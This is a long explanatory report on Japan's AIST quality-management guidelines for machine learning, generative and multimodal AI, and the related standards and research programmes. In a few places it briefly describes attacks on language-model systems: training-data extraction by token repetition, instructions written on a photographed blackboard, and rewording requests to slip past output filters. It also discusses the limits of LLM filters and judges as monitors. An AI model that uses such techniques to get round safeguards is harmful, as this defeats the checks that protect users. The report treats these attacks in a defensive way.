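| Quality in use | Correct warnings under varied plant conditions, early enough to prevent an accident and not so frequent that checking them takes up too much staff time |
| Risk avoidance, AISL 0.1 | As few missed abnormalities as possible, few errors about their place and severity, and detection by a set time |
| Performance, AIPL 1 | As few misjudgements as possible |
| Internal quality, Level 1 | For coverage, thorough sampling of normal operation; data from abnormal operation are optional |

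The last row is a sensible adaptation, because serious abnormalities are rare and a model can learn to flag departures from normal operation. But missed abnormalities are the main risk in this example, and the team cannot measure how many the model misses without abnormal data. Even if the plant has records of five independent abnormalities and the model detects them all, the usual calculation only rules out a miss rate above about 45 per cent. To support a rate below 10 per cent, the model would have to detect 29 out of 29. The team may have to use simulated faults or records from other plants, and show that they resemble the plant's own abnormalities.

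The council divides the work into 14 steps, from defining the system's purpose to updating it. The owner and the vendor set the external quality and its level during design, before anyone builds the model. After the acceptance inspection, they check all three layers again during operation. The council expects this to make negotiations easier, since a vendor can carry out the requirements for the agreed level instead of arguing at length about its methods. The owner still has to decide how many missed abnormalities are acceptable.

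There is some evidence that companies have used the plant guideline. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's summary of the second edition, *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, reports wider adoption since November 2020, about four months earlier. It also announces seven completed examples, which are based on actual assessments and cover all five use cases. These are better evidence of practical use than the fictional products in AIST's Reference Guide, but the summary does not name any companies or give the number of users.

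The second edition is based on the first edition of AIST's guidelines, so it lacks later additions such as the separate internal quality for continuous monitoring and recording.

### Citations in the AI Guidelines for Business

The AI Guidelines for Business are the government's general guidance for companies that develop, provide or use AI. The main text sets out principles and what companies should do to uphold them, and a long annex suggests how. Companies don't have to follow every suggestion in the annex.

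In November 2025, Yoshiki Seo of AIST told Japan's Consumer Commission that most of the concrete guidance in this document cites AIST's quality guidelines (slide in *AIセーフティーとリスクマネジメントについて*, 2025). Seo started the Guideline project, so the claim needs checking.

The annex to version 1.2, *AI事業者ガイドライン 別添（付属資料）* (2026), has twelve separate items for developers. In the first six, every reference list includes the fourth edition of the Guideline:

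| Subject of the item | Works in its reference list |
|---|---|
| Suitable training data | 2 |
| Bias in the data | 5 |
| Protecting people, property and the environment | 9 |
| Development that supports proper use | 1 |
| Bias in the model | 1 |
| Security | 9 |

The Guideline accounts for six of the 27 entries and is the only reference for two of the items. The next most frequent work, a handbook on AI risk from the American standards institute NIST, appears three times.

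By contrast, only two of the 20 goals in the part on corporate governance cite the Guideline. One advises companies to look for established ways to find where their AI falls short of their own policies, and lists the Guideline as one of three general sources. The other recommends the Guideline to companies that need to tell each other where their data came from and how the data are distributed.

Seo's claim is right for this sample of developer items but wrong for governance. The sample doesn't cover the advice for companies that provide or use AI systems, so it isn't enough to judge the claim for the whole annex.

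A citation in the annex is also limited evidence of a work's influence, because the references come at the end of each item and a reader usually cannot tell which advice came from which work. Under security, for example, the annex links many specific measures to ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard, or to NIST's publications.

One table in the annex comes directly from the Guideline, with credit. It sorts attacks on machine learning by the damage they do. An attacker can make a system malfunction by planting false training data, waste its computing power with specially designed inputs (a "sponge attack"), or work out confidential details of the model.

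The annex also describes an imaginary industrial AI developer that finds the plant guideline and AIST's Reference Guide and adopts parts of them. Ten real companies and the city of Kobe describe their own AI governance in the annex, and none names the Guideline. Engineers from four of the companies, NEC, Panasonic, Fujitsu and IBM, have sat on AIST's committee. The companies' accounts are mainly about organisation, so their developers may still use the Guideline.

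Two of the companies, NTT DATA and Amazon Web Services, instead report certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An independent body can issue this certificate, which the company can then show to customers. AIST's Guideline has no certification scheme and does not cover organisational management, so a company could reasonably use both.

None of the sampled passages cites AIST's separate guideline for generative AI, which came out ten months before version 1.2. The annex discusses generative AI and AI agents at length, but for technical quality these passages still refer developers to a 2023 guideline that AIST wrote mainly for supervised learning.

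### The government's guidebook on data quality

The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), in which AIST is a partner, wrote a data guidebook with data experts from the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency. The institute published the first version in March 2025. Version 1.02, Japan AISI's *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026), dates from May 2026. The guidebook isn't binding, and following it doesn't guarantee that a company meets any law or standard.

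The guidebook covers data from planning and collection to deletion, describes how an organisation plans, checks and improves data quality, and lists the characteristics that good data should have. For each characteristic, it gives points to check and examples of what can go wrong. For "timeliness", one example is correct data that arrive after someone has had to make the decision.

Japan AISI's guidebook distinguishes balance, which requires enough data from every relevant category, from representativeness, which requires the data to reflect real conditions. AIST makes much the same distinction between coverage and uniformity. But the guidebook draws heavily on international data standards, so the similarity does not prove that the idea came from AIST.

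The appendix borrows more clearly from AIST's fourth edition. It summarises the edition's purpose and three layers, and reproduces two figures, one of the overall structure and one of the internal qualities. It shows where data quality fits into AIST's method, but a developer would need the Guideline itself to apply the method, because the appendix doesn't explain how to set an AISL or what a team must do at each level. The summary is useful to foreign readers because the official version of the guidebook is in English, while AIST has published the fourth edition only in Japanese.

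### Functional safety standards

Engineers who put AI into dangerous machinery have an international reference in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469. It describes the properties of AI that matter for safety, the risks, and suitable methods and processes for three situations:

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| AI is part of a safety function | A camera model stops a robot when someone comes too close |
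| Conventional technology makes an AI-controlled machine safe | A laser scanner stops a vehicle that a model is steering |
| Engineers use AI to develop a safety function | A model helps to design the program that closes a valve |

AIST's warehouse vehicle follows the second approach. This usually makes the safety case easier to make, because engineers can apply established standards to the scanner and need to prove less about the model.

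As a technical report, TR 5469 offers information and good practice but no mandatory requirements, according to Nemko Digital, part of a certification business. A company therefore cannot show that a product is safe simply by citing the report.

The successor, TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024, four months after TR 5469 came out. It covers the same three situations. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body DIN, engineers are to use it together with existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC plans a second part with guidance and a third with examples. The third was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

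For users of the Guideline, TS 22440 could eventually supply the requirements that AIST has not written for AISL 2 to 4.

AIST's contribution to TR 5469 is less clear. In *AIセーフティに関する取り組み* (2026), AIST's Yutaka Oiwa places the report on a timeline beside AIST's own work but doesn't describe any part AIST played in writing it. TR 5469 and AIST's guidelines both draw on IEC 61508, which could explain much of the similarity between them. Without a record of who proposed what, AIST's influence on TR 5469 is possible but not established.

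AIST borrowed its general vocabulary of quality from existing international standards. Seo notes that AIST based its layers on the ISO/IEC 25000 series, an established family of software quality standards. Another standard that separates a product's quality in use from its internal properties may therefore be drawing on the same family rather than on AIST's guidelines.

The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep documents, provide for human oversight and monitor products after launch. Many of these requirements overlap with the Guideline. Companies can use harmonised European standards to show that they comply. Oiwa reports that AIST has mapped AI safety documents from ISO/IEC, the engineering association IEEE and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Such a map can help Japanese exporters find the right standard, but it is not evidence that the European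 documents draw on AIST's method.

### Standards that arrive too late

Oiwa argues that AI now develops too fast for the usual route from new technology to standard. The dates in this table are his:

| Technology | Breakthrough | Risks become visible | International document | AIST's first guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional software | 1960s or 1970s | Gradually, as the technology developed | 2000, the software part of IEC 61508 | None |
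| Deep learning | 2012 | About 2019, for example in self-driving cars | About 2024, TR 5469 | 2020, after work that began in 2016 |
| Generative AI | About 2022 | About 2023 to 2024 | Unknown | 2025, after work that began in 2023 |

Standards for conventional software had about 30 years to develop alongside the technology. TR 5469 was published twelve years after the breakthrough in deep learning, but the risks of deep learning also took about seven years to become visible. The risks of generative AI appeared within one or two years.

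The comparison is rough, since nobody can date a breakthrough or the appearance of a risk exactly. It is also generous to the standards bodies, because TR 5469 contains no requirements. By April 2026, deep learning had gone fourteen years without them. On the other hand, there was no clear problem to solve for much of the original twelve years, and TR 5469 appeared about five years after risks became visible. At the same pace, a comparable document for generative AI would arrive in 2028 or 2029, probably after companies had moved on to quite different systems.

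AIST has become faster at producing guidelines. Its first for machine learning took about four years, and its first for generative AI took about two. A research institute can publish as soon as its committee agrees, while an international standard needs several rounds of comments and votes. However, the institute's guideline carries less authority than a standard, and other bodies still have to take it up. The three ministries did so within five months, partly because their working group had started before AIST published.

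Seo compares generative AI with the car. Japan's road deaths fell from about 16,000 in 1970 to 2,600 in 2023 as people responded to accidents with traffic rules, pavements, signals and education. That worked while cars changed gradually. Seo likens the arrival of generative AI to sports cars, heavy lorries and flying cars all appearing at once on the roads of the early twentieth century. Waiting for accidents before writing rules could lead to disasters, so Seo wants developers and consumers to plan for new AI abilities before they arrive.

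Tests of a single product may also miss some of these problems. Seo describes an AI agent that plans a week's business trip. It reserves every hotel in the area that allows free cancellation, settles the itinerary and then cancels the rooms it doesn't need. The customer gets a good trip, and the agent breaks no rule. If thousands of agents do the same, hotels can no longer tell which bookings are real, even though each agent might pass its own quality checks.

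## The guidelines for generative and multimodal AI

AIST wrote the Guideline mainly for companies that can inspect their training data and, for example, collect more pictures of snow if they have too few. But a company that builds a chatbot on another firm's large language model usually can't see the model's training data, and often can access the model only over the internet. AIST first addressed this in an annex to the fourth edition, *機械学習品質マネジメントにおけるAIの新潮流への対応* (AIST 2023). It then published *生成AI品質マネジメントガイドライン* (AIST 2025) on generative AI and *マルチモーダルAI品質マネジメントガイドライン* (AIST 2026) on multimodal AI, which combines several kinds of data, such as text and pictures.

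### What changes when the model comes from outside

One of the two problems the annex identifies is how to divide the work along the supply chain. The maker of a foundation model trains it for many possible uses and cannot know them all. The company that builds a product on the model knows the use but has no part in the main training. That company therefore cannot directly correct a fault that matters for its product, and the model's maker, which could correct it, may not know that it matters.

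Whether a fault in a model matters often depends on how the model is used. If it invents facts, a novelist looking for ideas may not mind, but a railway passenger asking about a refund will. AIST classes problems with accuracy, usefulness, safety and fairness as dependent on use. Violations of privacy, trade secrets or copyright can cause trouble in any use, so the model's maker has a larger role in preventing them.

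The other problem is that training data can reappear in the output. A language model can reproduce whole passages it learned from, or fragments and slightly changed versions of them, often without naming the source. A model that classifies traffic lights doesn't have this problem because it can only output red, yellow or green. AIST's generative guideline cites a 2023 finding by Nasr and colleagues that a language model asked to repeat the same token (a word or part of a word) hundreds of times was likely to break off and start printing training data.

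The builder remains mainly responsible to its customers, but it cannot judge the copyright risk without knowing what data the model was trained on. AIST therefore advises builders to choose models, free or paid, whose makers disclose enough information for quality management. This division of work covers technical tasks and does not settle legal liability. In 2023, European lawmakers were considering duties for model makers in the AI Act, while their draft machinery rules kept the maker of the finished product liable to users.

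### Requirements instead of training data

The generative AI guideline came out on 26 May 2025 and is mainly for companies that build or run systems on other firms' models. It covers the whole system except the training of the foundation model. AIST reasons that system builders can do little to change a ready-made model, and that very few quality requirements are the same for every use.

*先端AIの品質マネジメントについての今後の展望*, by AIST researchers Oiwa and Konishi (2025), reduces the guideline to three rules: the system's use determines its quality goals, developers build in quality outside the model, and they choose a model whose maker discloses suitable information.

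These rules change what developers check a system against. Under the fourth edition, the training data act as an unwritten specification because they show the model what to do. A language model's training data cover too much to specify any one product, so AIST returns to written requirements, as for ordinary software. Developers must bring out the abilities the product needs and suppress the others, a task AIST compares to taming a wild horse at a rodeo.

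The guideline also covers fewer risks than its title suggests. A report published for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul listed thirteen risks, and the guideline covers four of them in detail: faulty products, bias, privacy and copyright. It largely leaves out malicious use, because a voluntary guideline cannot constrain malicious people. It discusses loss of control over AI, job losses and environmental damage only in general terms.

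### Ten qualities without levels

AIST adapted its list of qualities from the ISO/IEC 25000 series. The table applies the list to an imaginary chatbot that answers questions about railway refunds. The last column gives the nearest external quality in the fourth edition, though the matches are approximate.

| Quality | For the refund chatbot | Fourth edition |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements satisfaction | It answers refund questions as specified | AI performance |
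| Reliability | It gives consistent answers and recovers from faults | None |
| Interaction capability | Passengers can tell what it is for and can stop it | None |
| Security | It protects its instructions and customer records | Security |
| Safety | It does not cause harm, even after a fault | Risk avoidance |
| Privacy | It does not reveal personal data | Privacy |
| Fairness | It has no unintended bias against any group | Fairness |
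| Performance efficiency | It answers quickly without wasting computing power | None |
| Portability | The railway can move it to other computers | None |
| Maintainability | Developers can easily change its parts | None |

AIST calls its list of qualities for generative AI a catalogue, from which developers pick the ones their product needs. The catalogue has no equivalent of the AI Safety Level (AISL) scale in the earlier machine learning guideline, so the developer of a medical chatbot cannot look up how much checking it needs. The fourth edition of the earlier guideline still helps when a language model does a conventional task, such as sorting complaints into fixed categories. AIST says developers can then use that edition's instructions for test data unchanged.

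Under reliability, AIST asks for output consistency, which means that answers to the same question agree in content. Most systems let developers make the output less random by lowering a setting called temperature, but answers can vary even at zero, partly because of how graphics processors carry out the calculations. The railway therefore needs to ask each test question several times.

AIST also distinguishes between justifying an answer with an outside source, such as the refund rule, and having the model describe its own reasoning. The model's description may make the user more confident without making the answer more likely to be true.

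AIST warns against relying on general tests of a model's fairness. A model may respond well when asked whether men or women should do the housework, but worse when asked which of them should hand in a certain document at work. Standard tests cover stereotypes that researchers chose in advance, so a builder has to add questions from the product's setting.

### Building quality around the model

When a passenger asks the chatbot for a refund, several pieces of software handle the question before and after the model does. The railway can use each one to improve the answer or stop a bad one.

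An input filter looks for messages that should not reach the model. These messages are hard to define precisely, so developers often use a second language model as the filter. AIST says this can be quite effective but makes the filter's quality harder to manage.

The system then searches the railway's rules for relevant passages. In the usual method, software divides the documents into short pieces and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question and compares the two:

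similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖),

where *q* is the vector for the question and *d* the vector for a piece of text. The closer the result is to 1, the more similar the two should be in meaning. Developers decide how similar a piece must be and how many pieces to pass on. A high score does not mean that the text is right. Last year's refund rule may be almost identical to this year's, so the railway also has to keep its documents up to date and record where they came from. AIST recommends letting neighbouring pieces overlap, so that a small change in the question doesn't cause a sudden change in the result.

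Next, software combines the retrieved text and the passenger's question with the system prompt, the developers' standing instructions to the model. Developers write these instructions by trial and error, which also shows them whether the model can do the job. AIST wants them to give each paragraph a clear role and to treat the passenger's message as data, so that the model doesn't follow commands hidden in it. The instructions should also give retrieved text priority over what the model learned in training. AIST concedes that instructions alone cannot reliably stop people from bypassing a model's restrictions.

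An output filter checks the model's answer before the passenger sees it. The filter might look for personal data or dangerous advice. AIST calls it the last line of defence, because no earlier step can guarantee a suitable answer. If the system also uses outside services, such as a booking database, the model decides what to request from them. Developers cannot foresee every request, so software has to check permissions and set time limits as requests occur.

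The system logs the information passing between its parts. If the chatbot promises a refund that the rules do not allow, the logs can show whether the search found the wrong rule, the model misread the right one, or the filter missed the mistake.

Before launch, the team tests the parts and then the whole system. AIST recommends attacking both the model and the finished system to find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. The model's developer may already have red-teamed it, but a model from Europe or America may need further ethical tests before a company uses it in Asia.

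### Choosing and replacing a model

A builder choosing a model needs to know what data it was trained on, how its maker tested it and which uses the licence forbids. If the product conflicts with the licence, the model may refuse to answer, or the maker may cut off access. AIST would like makers to provide this information in a standard form, called an AI bill of materials. No such standard existed in autumn 2024, though some makers published "model cards" or "system cards" containing similar information.

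AIST admits that builders generally cannot demand quality management from a model's maker. They can only prefer makers that disclose more, which may leave them little choice if the most capable models come with the least information.

Replacing a model takes more work than replacing most software parts. Even two models from the same series can respond differently to the same prompt, so AIST treats the prompt, the model and the output filter as a set to test together. After changing the model, the team has to start again by checking whether the system still meets its basic requirements.

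### Why people disagree about pictures

The multimodal guideline of 30 March 2026, which AIST wrote under a NEDO programme on AI safety, covers systems that take text and still images as input and produce text. AIST sees getting people to agree on how to judge the output as a central difficulty. A picture contains so much that people with different purposes notice different things and describe them in different words. For example, a shop may want to know the colour of a coat, while a tailor looks at the seams. Unless the people involved agree on the right answer, they cannot set a stable pass mark.

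AIST's remedy starts by separating information that both pictures and text can express from information that only one of them expresses well. The shared information includes which objects are present and their number, colour and position. A photograph cannot confirm where a coat was made, however, and the exact texture of its cloth is hard to describe in words. AIST wants teams to write down this boundary at the start and test the two kinds of information separately. Otherwise they may fail a model for not detecting something that the picture does not show.

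For the common domain, AIST defines four levels of cross-modal reference, the ability to match words to what is in a picture:

| Level | What the model must get right | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether an object is present and what kind it is | The text calls a bicycle a car |
| 2 | Which property belongs to which object | A red car beside a white house becomes "a red house" |
| 3 | How objects relate to each other or to the frame | The text puts a desk on the wrong side of a man |
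| 4 | What the scene means | The text describes a festival as a riot |

Unlike an AISL, these levels don't set how reliable a product must be, so a product that needs only Level 1 may still need to be extremely reliable. AIST recommends using the lowest levels that are sufficient, and Level 4 only where an abstract judgement is unavoidable. Even then, developers should try to break the judgement into facts that people can check. For example, before the system reports a riot, it could list broken windows or people fighting.

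The test data should include near misses, such as a correct caption beside one that swaps the colours of a car and a house. AIST also suggests marking, sentence by sentence, whether the picture supports each claim, which can catch an invented detail in a mostly correct description.

### Modular, native and hybrid models

How easily a team can correct such mistakes depends on how the model combines pictures and text. AIST distinguishes three designs and notes that others use the terms for them differently.

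| Design | How it works | Consequences for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | An image model turns the picture into numbers, and a connecting layer translates them for a language model. Developers mainly train the connecting layer | Developers can trace and correct errors step by step, but small changes easily affect Levels 2 and 3 |
| Native | One model processes text and pictures together, and developers train all of it | It can learn closer connections, but is expensive, harder to interpret and may need complete retraining after a change |
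| Hybrid | It has a connecting layer, but developers train several parts together | They can correct parts of it, but the results may be unstable if they don't decide clearly which parts to train |

A quick test can show whether a model matches pictures with text at all. The team gives the model a picture and many captions and checks how often the right caption is among the best *K* matches. If it is among the top five for 920 of 1,000 pictures, the R@5 score is 92 per cent. AIST uses such scores only as a preliminary check. The final decision depends on tests at the required levels, because a model can find the right caption among descriptions of beaches and kitchens without being able to identify which object is red.

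Most builders buy the model and cannot retrain it, whatever its design, so AIST relies on much the same surrounding software as in the generative guideline. It adds a gradual launch, in which the system first runs alongside the existing process without affecting decisions, then serves a limited group, and then everyone. Approval at each stage requires test results. For each output, the team records at least the input's identifier, the prompt and model versions, the retrieved sources, the filter's result and the reason for the final decision.

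### Inspecting a bridge

One of AIST's three fictional worked examples is a system that helps people inspect bridges and tunnels. Its users may be new inspectors, who could overlook common defects, or chief engineers, who decide what to repair. AIST wants the team to establish which group the system is for before designing anything.

Suppose a photograph shows a crack in a concrete pier with a rust stain below it. The system could make several kinds of statement:

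| Statement | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| "There is a crack" | Level 1 |
| "The crack is diagonal" | Level 2 |
| "The rust stain starts at the crack" | Level 3 |
| "The steel inside may be corroding, so this pier should have priority" | Level 4 |
| "The pier dates from 1968" | Outside the common domain |

For new inspectors, AIST asks mainly for Levels 1 and 2. The system lists each defect's name and location, and the team tests whether they are correct. For chief engineers, it builds on Levels 2 and 3 and adds abstract judgement only where necessary. For them, the system considers several defects together, compares them with earlier inspections and suggests repairs. The team has to test whether the suggestions are sound and whether the wording fits the uncertainty. For example, the system can reasonably write "may be corroding" but not "is corroding", because the photograph does not confirm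 corrosion.

The age of the pier has to come from drawings or inspection records, and the system should name the document it used. An output filter checks for claims that are too definite, and a person makes the final decision. Before launch, inspectors test the system to learn what it tends to miss and when it raises false alarms.

The example doesn't fit the levels perfectly. By AIST's definition, an object's position in the picture belongs to Level 3, yet new inspectors need to know where each defect is. A team that tested only Levels 1 and 2 could approve a system that correctly identifies a crack but reports it in the wrong place. The example also mentions video, although the guideline is mainly about still pictures. It sets no pass marks, so the bridge's owner has to decide how many missed cracks are acceptable.

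The multimodal guideline also covers only systems that make a single pass from input to output. Such a system may look things up or calculate, but it does not repeat steps by itself or change anything in the outside world. The guideline leaves security to the next edition, although AIST knows of many reported attacks on multimodal models. The generative guideline mentions one that the multimodal guideline does not, in which an attacker writes instructions on a blackboard and photographs it, and the model follows the instructions in the picture.

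### Whether the surrounding software is enough

In *マルチモーダルAIのセーフティと共通基盤*, Oiwa (2026) summarizes the generative guideline's approach as taking a foundation model that does not correspond to the specification and adding external guardrails that do. This can work well for a narrow use. For example, passengers can check the refund chatbot's answers if it shows the relevant rule beside each one, and a wrong answer does limited damage if the chatbot cannot pay out money. In AIST's multimodal examples, people also make the final decisions, except for obvious violations in social media moderation.

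The approach is weaker where safety depends on the filters. AIST accepts that generative systems will sometimes produce unsuitable content and calls input cleaning an immature technology. Its advice on filters contains no measured error rates, so builders have to test their own systems to find them.

Even a good filter can leave many errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day, 100 of them harmful. Its output filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others.

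| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 95 | 5 |
| Acceptable answers | 999 | 98,901 |

Five harmful answers still reach users every day, and about 91 per cent of the answers the filter blocks are acceptable. A stricter filter would catch more harmful answers but probably also block more good ones. The railway might accept this result, but a chatbot that recommends doses of medicine would need a far better one. In the multimodal guideline, AIST asks teams to measure both how many bad outputs the filter catches and how many of the outputs it flags are actually bad.

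The 95 per cent figure also holds only for answers like those in the test, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until an answer gets through. A filter that is itself a language model may miss the same problems as the chatbot, especially if both come from the same maker. A model used as a judge can also miss a serious fault until someone describes it, as in the Initiative's example about tax-free investment accounts, and AIST's guidelines do not report how often such judges agree with experts. There is therefore little evidence here that one model can reliably check another.

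AIST addresses the remaining uncertainty through disclosure, acceptance tests and new tests after every update. It recommends contracts that require the supplier to announce new versions, keep its disclosures up to date and help investigate serious incidents. This is sensible, but a small company that buys a standard online service may not be able to negotiate these terms. AIST also wants builders to be able to return to an earlier version after a bad update, which is possible only while the supplier still offers that version.

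Repeated tests are good at finding common faults, but the chatbot in the table lets through only one harmful answer in 20,000. By the usual calculation, the team would need about 60,000 tests without a harmful answer after each update to show that the new version does no worse. People could hardly mark that many answers, and if a model marks them, the result depends on that model's reliability.

AIST's method is therefore most convincing where mistakes do little harm, or where a person or an ordinary program can check each result. If a public chatbot could cause serious harm, following the method would not show that its failures are rare enough.

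The method is also incomplete for AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions. In May 2025 AIST said that the largest developers already offered systems that could operate a computer, but it left the quality of these systems' planning to a later revision. Two months later, Oiwa and Konishi wrote that they had tried hard but were not at all in time, though they still thought the guideline was useful. An agent can delete a file or send a payment before anyone reads its final answer, so its builder has to check each action before it takes effect.

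## The 2025 AI safety research programme and the partnership with Japan's AI Safety Institute

AIST wrote the multimodal guideline as part of P25006, a NEDO programme on AI safety that ran from April 2025 to March 2026. Researchers in the programme also studied how doctors should handle disagreements with AI and built a test environment for systems that watch over people at home.

Through its partnership with the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), AIST could bring its quality methods to many companies that never read its guidelines. AIST has a clear role in Japan AISI's work on robots, but its part in the general evaluation guide is much harder to establish.

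### Funding and partners

METI set out its plan for the programme in *AIセーフティ強化に関する研究開発構想* (January 2025). It argued that researchers had studied many individual attacks on AI and defences against them, but nobody had a systematic way to assess how safe a model or system was. It also worried that Japanese AI products would be harder to sell if other countries agreed on safety rules without Japan. The money came from BRIDGE, a Cabinet Office scheme for bringing research into practical use, and passed through METI to NEDO. The plan contains no budget figure.

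NEDO's call for proposals closed on 17 March 2025, according to Chiba University's *AIセーフティ強化に関する研究開発(2025年度)* (2025). NEDO chose AIST and two companies, Citadel AI and Corpy, as contractors. Work began on 23 April under Yutaka Oiwa, according to AIST's *NEDO Consignment Business "Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement"*. The subcontractors were the University of Tokyo, the University of the Ryukyus, Nagoya University and Tokyo University of Science.

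The partners presented their main results on 28 May 2026 in a press release, *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (PR Times, 2026). The table compares these results with METI's plan.

| Research item | What METI wanted | Main results announced |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Methods for evaluating and managing safety | Criteria, prototype tools and trial evaluations for data, models and whole systems | Design guidance for decisions that doctors make with AI |
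| 2. Safety in particular applications | Evaluation methods for daily life, tried on five products or services | A test platform and dataset for monitoring systems |
| 3. Standards and guidance | A safety guideline, guides for companies and contributions to ISO/IEC standards | The multimodal guideline, a practice guide and an evaluation protocol |

The partners do not mention the five trials, but they announced only some of their results. They had little time for trials, since the contract lasted just over eleven months and AIST published the multimodal guideline the day before the contract ended.

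*AIロボティクス分野等の安全性に係る事業実証・研究開発事業* (2026) describes the follow-on project METI planned for fiscal 2026, again without a budget figure. METI pays AIST directly instead of going through NEDO, and the project focuses more on robots that work alongside people. By March 2027, METI wants trials of four products or services, a guide for companies on multimodal AI and a guideline for AI agents. AIST would then publish the agent guideline almost two years after its generative AI guideline, which left out much of the subject.

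### When a doctor and an AI disagree

AIST and the University of the Ryukyus studied what should happen when a doctor and an AI system read the same medical image differently. In discussions with doctors, they worked out what extra information and reasons the system should present, and how the screen should support the decision. They also confirmed that people who make the final decision may misjudge how accurate the AI is, and that this can affect how they use it. The announcement omits the number of doctors and the size of the effect.

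A calculation shows why such a misjudgement matters. Suppose that a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 85 per cent of images and the AI for 90 per cent, and that their errors are independent. They disagree on 22 per cent of images, made up of 13.5 per cent where the AI is right and 8.5 per cent where the doctor is right.

| What the doctor does after a disagreement | Correct final answers |
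|---|---|
| Always keeps the first opinion | 85% |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 90% |
| Always recognises which answer is right | 98.5% |

A doctor who wrongly believes the AI is only 80 per cent accurate will expect to be right in most disagreements. By keeping their first opinion each time, the doctor loses five percentage points of accuracy. But even a doctor who knows the AI's true accuracy can reach only 90 per cent by always deferring to it. To do better, the doctor needs information about the particular image, such as where the system found an abnormality.

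In practice, the best possible result would probably be below 98.5 per cent, because a blurred image can mislead both. Explanations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. A hospital would therefore need to measure whether the extra information improves final diagnoses and whether doctors like having it.

### Falls in a virtual home

A monitoring system in a care home should detect when someone falls. Developers have few recordings to train or test it with because falls are rare, homes differ, residents have a right to privacy, and researchers can't ask elderly volunteers to fall.

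AIST listed the events that such a system should recognise and recorded people's behaviour in living labs, which are rooms set up for research on daily life. It then used a virtual living lab to generate more data, including falls and stumbles. Developers can use the dataset to test situations that are hard to record. The Human-centric AI Lifetech Consortium formed in April 2026 to discuss safety tests for monitoring systems, and it plans to use the dataset.

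The generated falls may be easier to recognise than real ones. A virtual person may fall in a typical way in a tidy room, while a real resident slides slowly off a bed behind a table. The artificially faint digits in AIST's postal-code example had a similar weakness. Developers could check for this with a small set of recordings of real falls not used to generate the virtual ones.

### Forgetting, confidence and rules

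In May 2026 Oiwa named several further results from the research but gave no methods or test scores. They include multimodal AI that interprets users' intentions correctly and copes with uncertain events. Others concern false information in training data, the reliability of outputs for large spatial datasets, and models aligned with written rules.

A language model may repeat a false claim that it learned in training. Its maker could delete the claim from the data and train a new model, but that would be very expensive. In selective forgetting, also called machine unlearning, developers change the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the claim. Ideally,

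*P*_edited(*y* | *x*) ≈ *P*_retrained(*y* | *x*)

for every input *x* and output *y*, where the retrained model is one that developers trained from the start without the false data.

Developers usually can't afford to train that second model for comparison, so they check the result indirectly. They test whether the edited model still repeats the claim, including when someone rephrases the question or asks in another language, and whether it answers unrelated questions as well as before. A larger change to the model may remove the claim more thoroughly but damage more of its other knowledge.

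Making a model forget a false claim does not teach it the true one. A model that forgets the wrong deadline for a railway refund may give another wrong one. The railway would still need to give it the current rules, as AIST's generative AI guideline recommends. Selective forgetting is also mainly useful to companies that can change the model itself, and many builders of AI systems cannot.

The work on spatial data concerns how far to trust each output. Spatial data include maps and laser scans of streets. If a model labels many points on a map with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent of those labels should be correct. A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error:

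error = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|,

where each group *k* contains the *n*ₖ outputs with similar stated confidence and *n* is the total number. An error of zero looks ideal, but it can hide a serious fault, as in this invented example with equal numbers of points from each area:

| Area | Stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| City | 80% | 90% |
| Countryside | 80% | 70% |
| Both together | 80% | 80% |

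The calibration error for the whole map is zero, although the model is overconfident throughout the countryside. A delivery robot that relied on these figures could take too many risks there. A larger dataset does not fix the problem, partly because neighbouring points are not independent tests. Engineers therefore need to check confidence separately for each kind of place, much as they check data for each case under the Guideline.

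In rule-based alignment, developers write rules for how a language model should behave and train it to follow them. An evaluator can test whether the model follows the rules, but following them is enough only if they cover the danger. In the Initiative's example about tax-free investment accounts, the rules at first did not. A safety evaluation therefore also needs to include situations the developers did not consider.

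### Robots that touch people and AI that designs molecules

Oiwa also lists research on several layers of safety technology for robots that touch the human body. AIST's warehouse vehicle is simpler to make safe, because a laser scanner can stop it whenever someone gets too close. A robot that helps a patient out of bed has to touch the patient, so its safety layers cannot simply prevent contact. They might instead limit force and speed, or detect that an arm is in the wrong position. Stopping can also be dangerous if the robot is holding someone halfway between a bed and a chair.

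AIST is building a database of harmful molecules for the life sciences and a prototype model that predicts whether the output of a scientific AI could be harmful. A laboratory could use the model to screen new molecules before making them. But someone looking for a poison could use the same predictions to choose the most toxic candidate, so AIST would have to consider who may use both the database and the model. Design systems also produce new molecules, and a screening model may be least reliable for those unlike any in its database.

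AIST has also studied how to assess the risk from scientific predictions that contradict known laws, and how to control language models to keep experiments safe. For public spaces, it collected background pictures that detection software mistakes for people.

### Testing within a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, sets no limit on how many wrong answers a chatbot may give. Corpy's protocol connects the standard to technical tests and has three phases: analysis, testing and reporting. Corpy also wrote an implementation guide and templates for the evaluation.

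It tried the protocol on a customer support system with a visual language model, which can answer questions about pictures. A customer might send a photograph of a damaged charger and ask whether it is safe to use. In the analysis phase, a team could identify a wrong "yes" as a serious risk. In the testing phase, the team could try many pictures of damaged chargers, including some with misleading text. It would then report the failures to the product's managers, who could delay the launch or restrict what the system answers.

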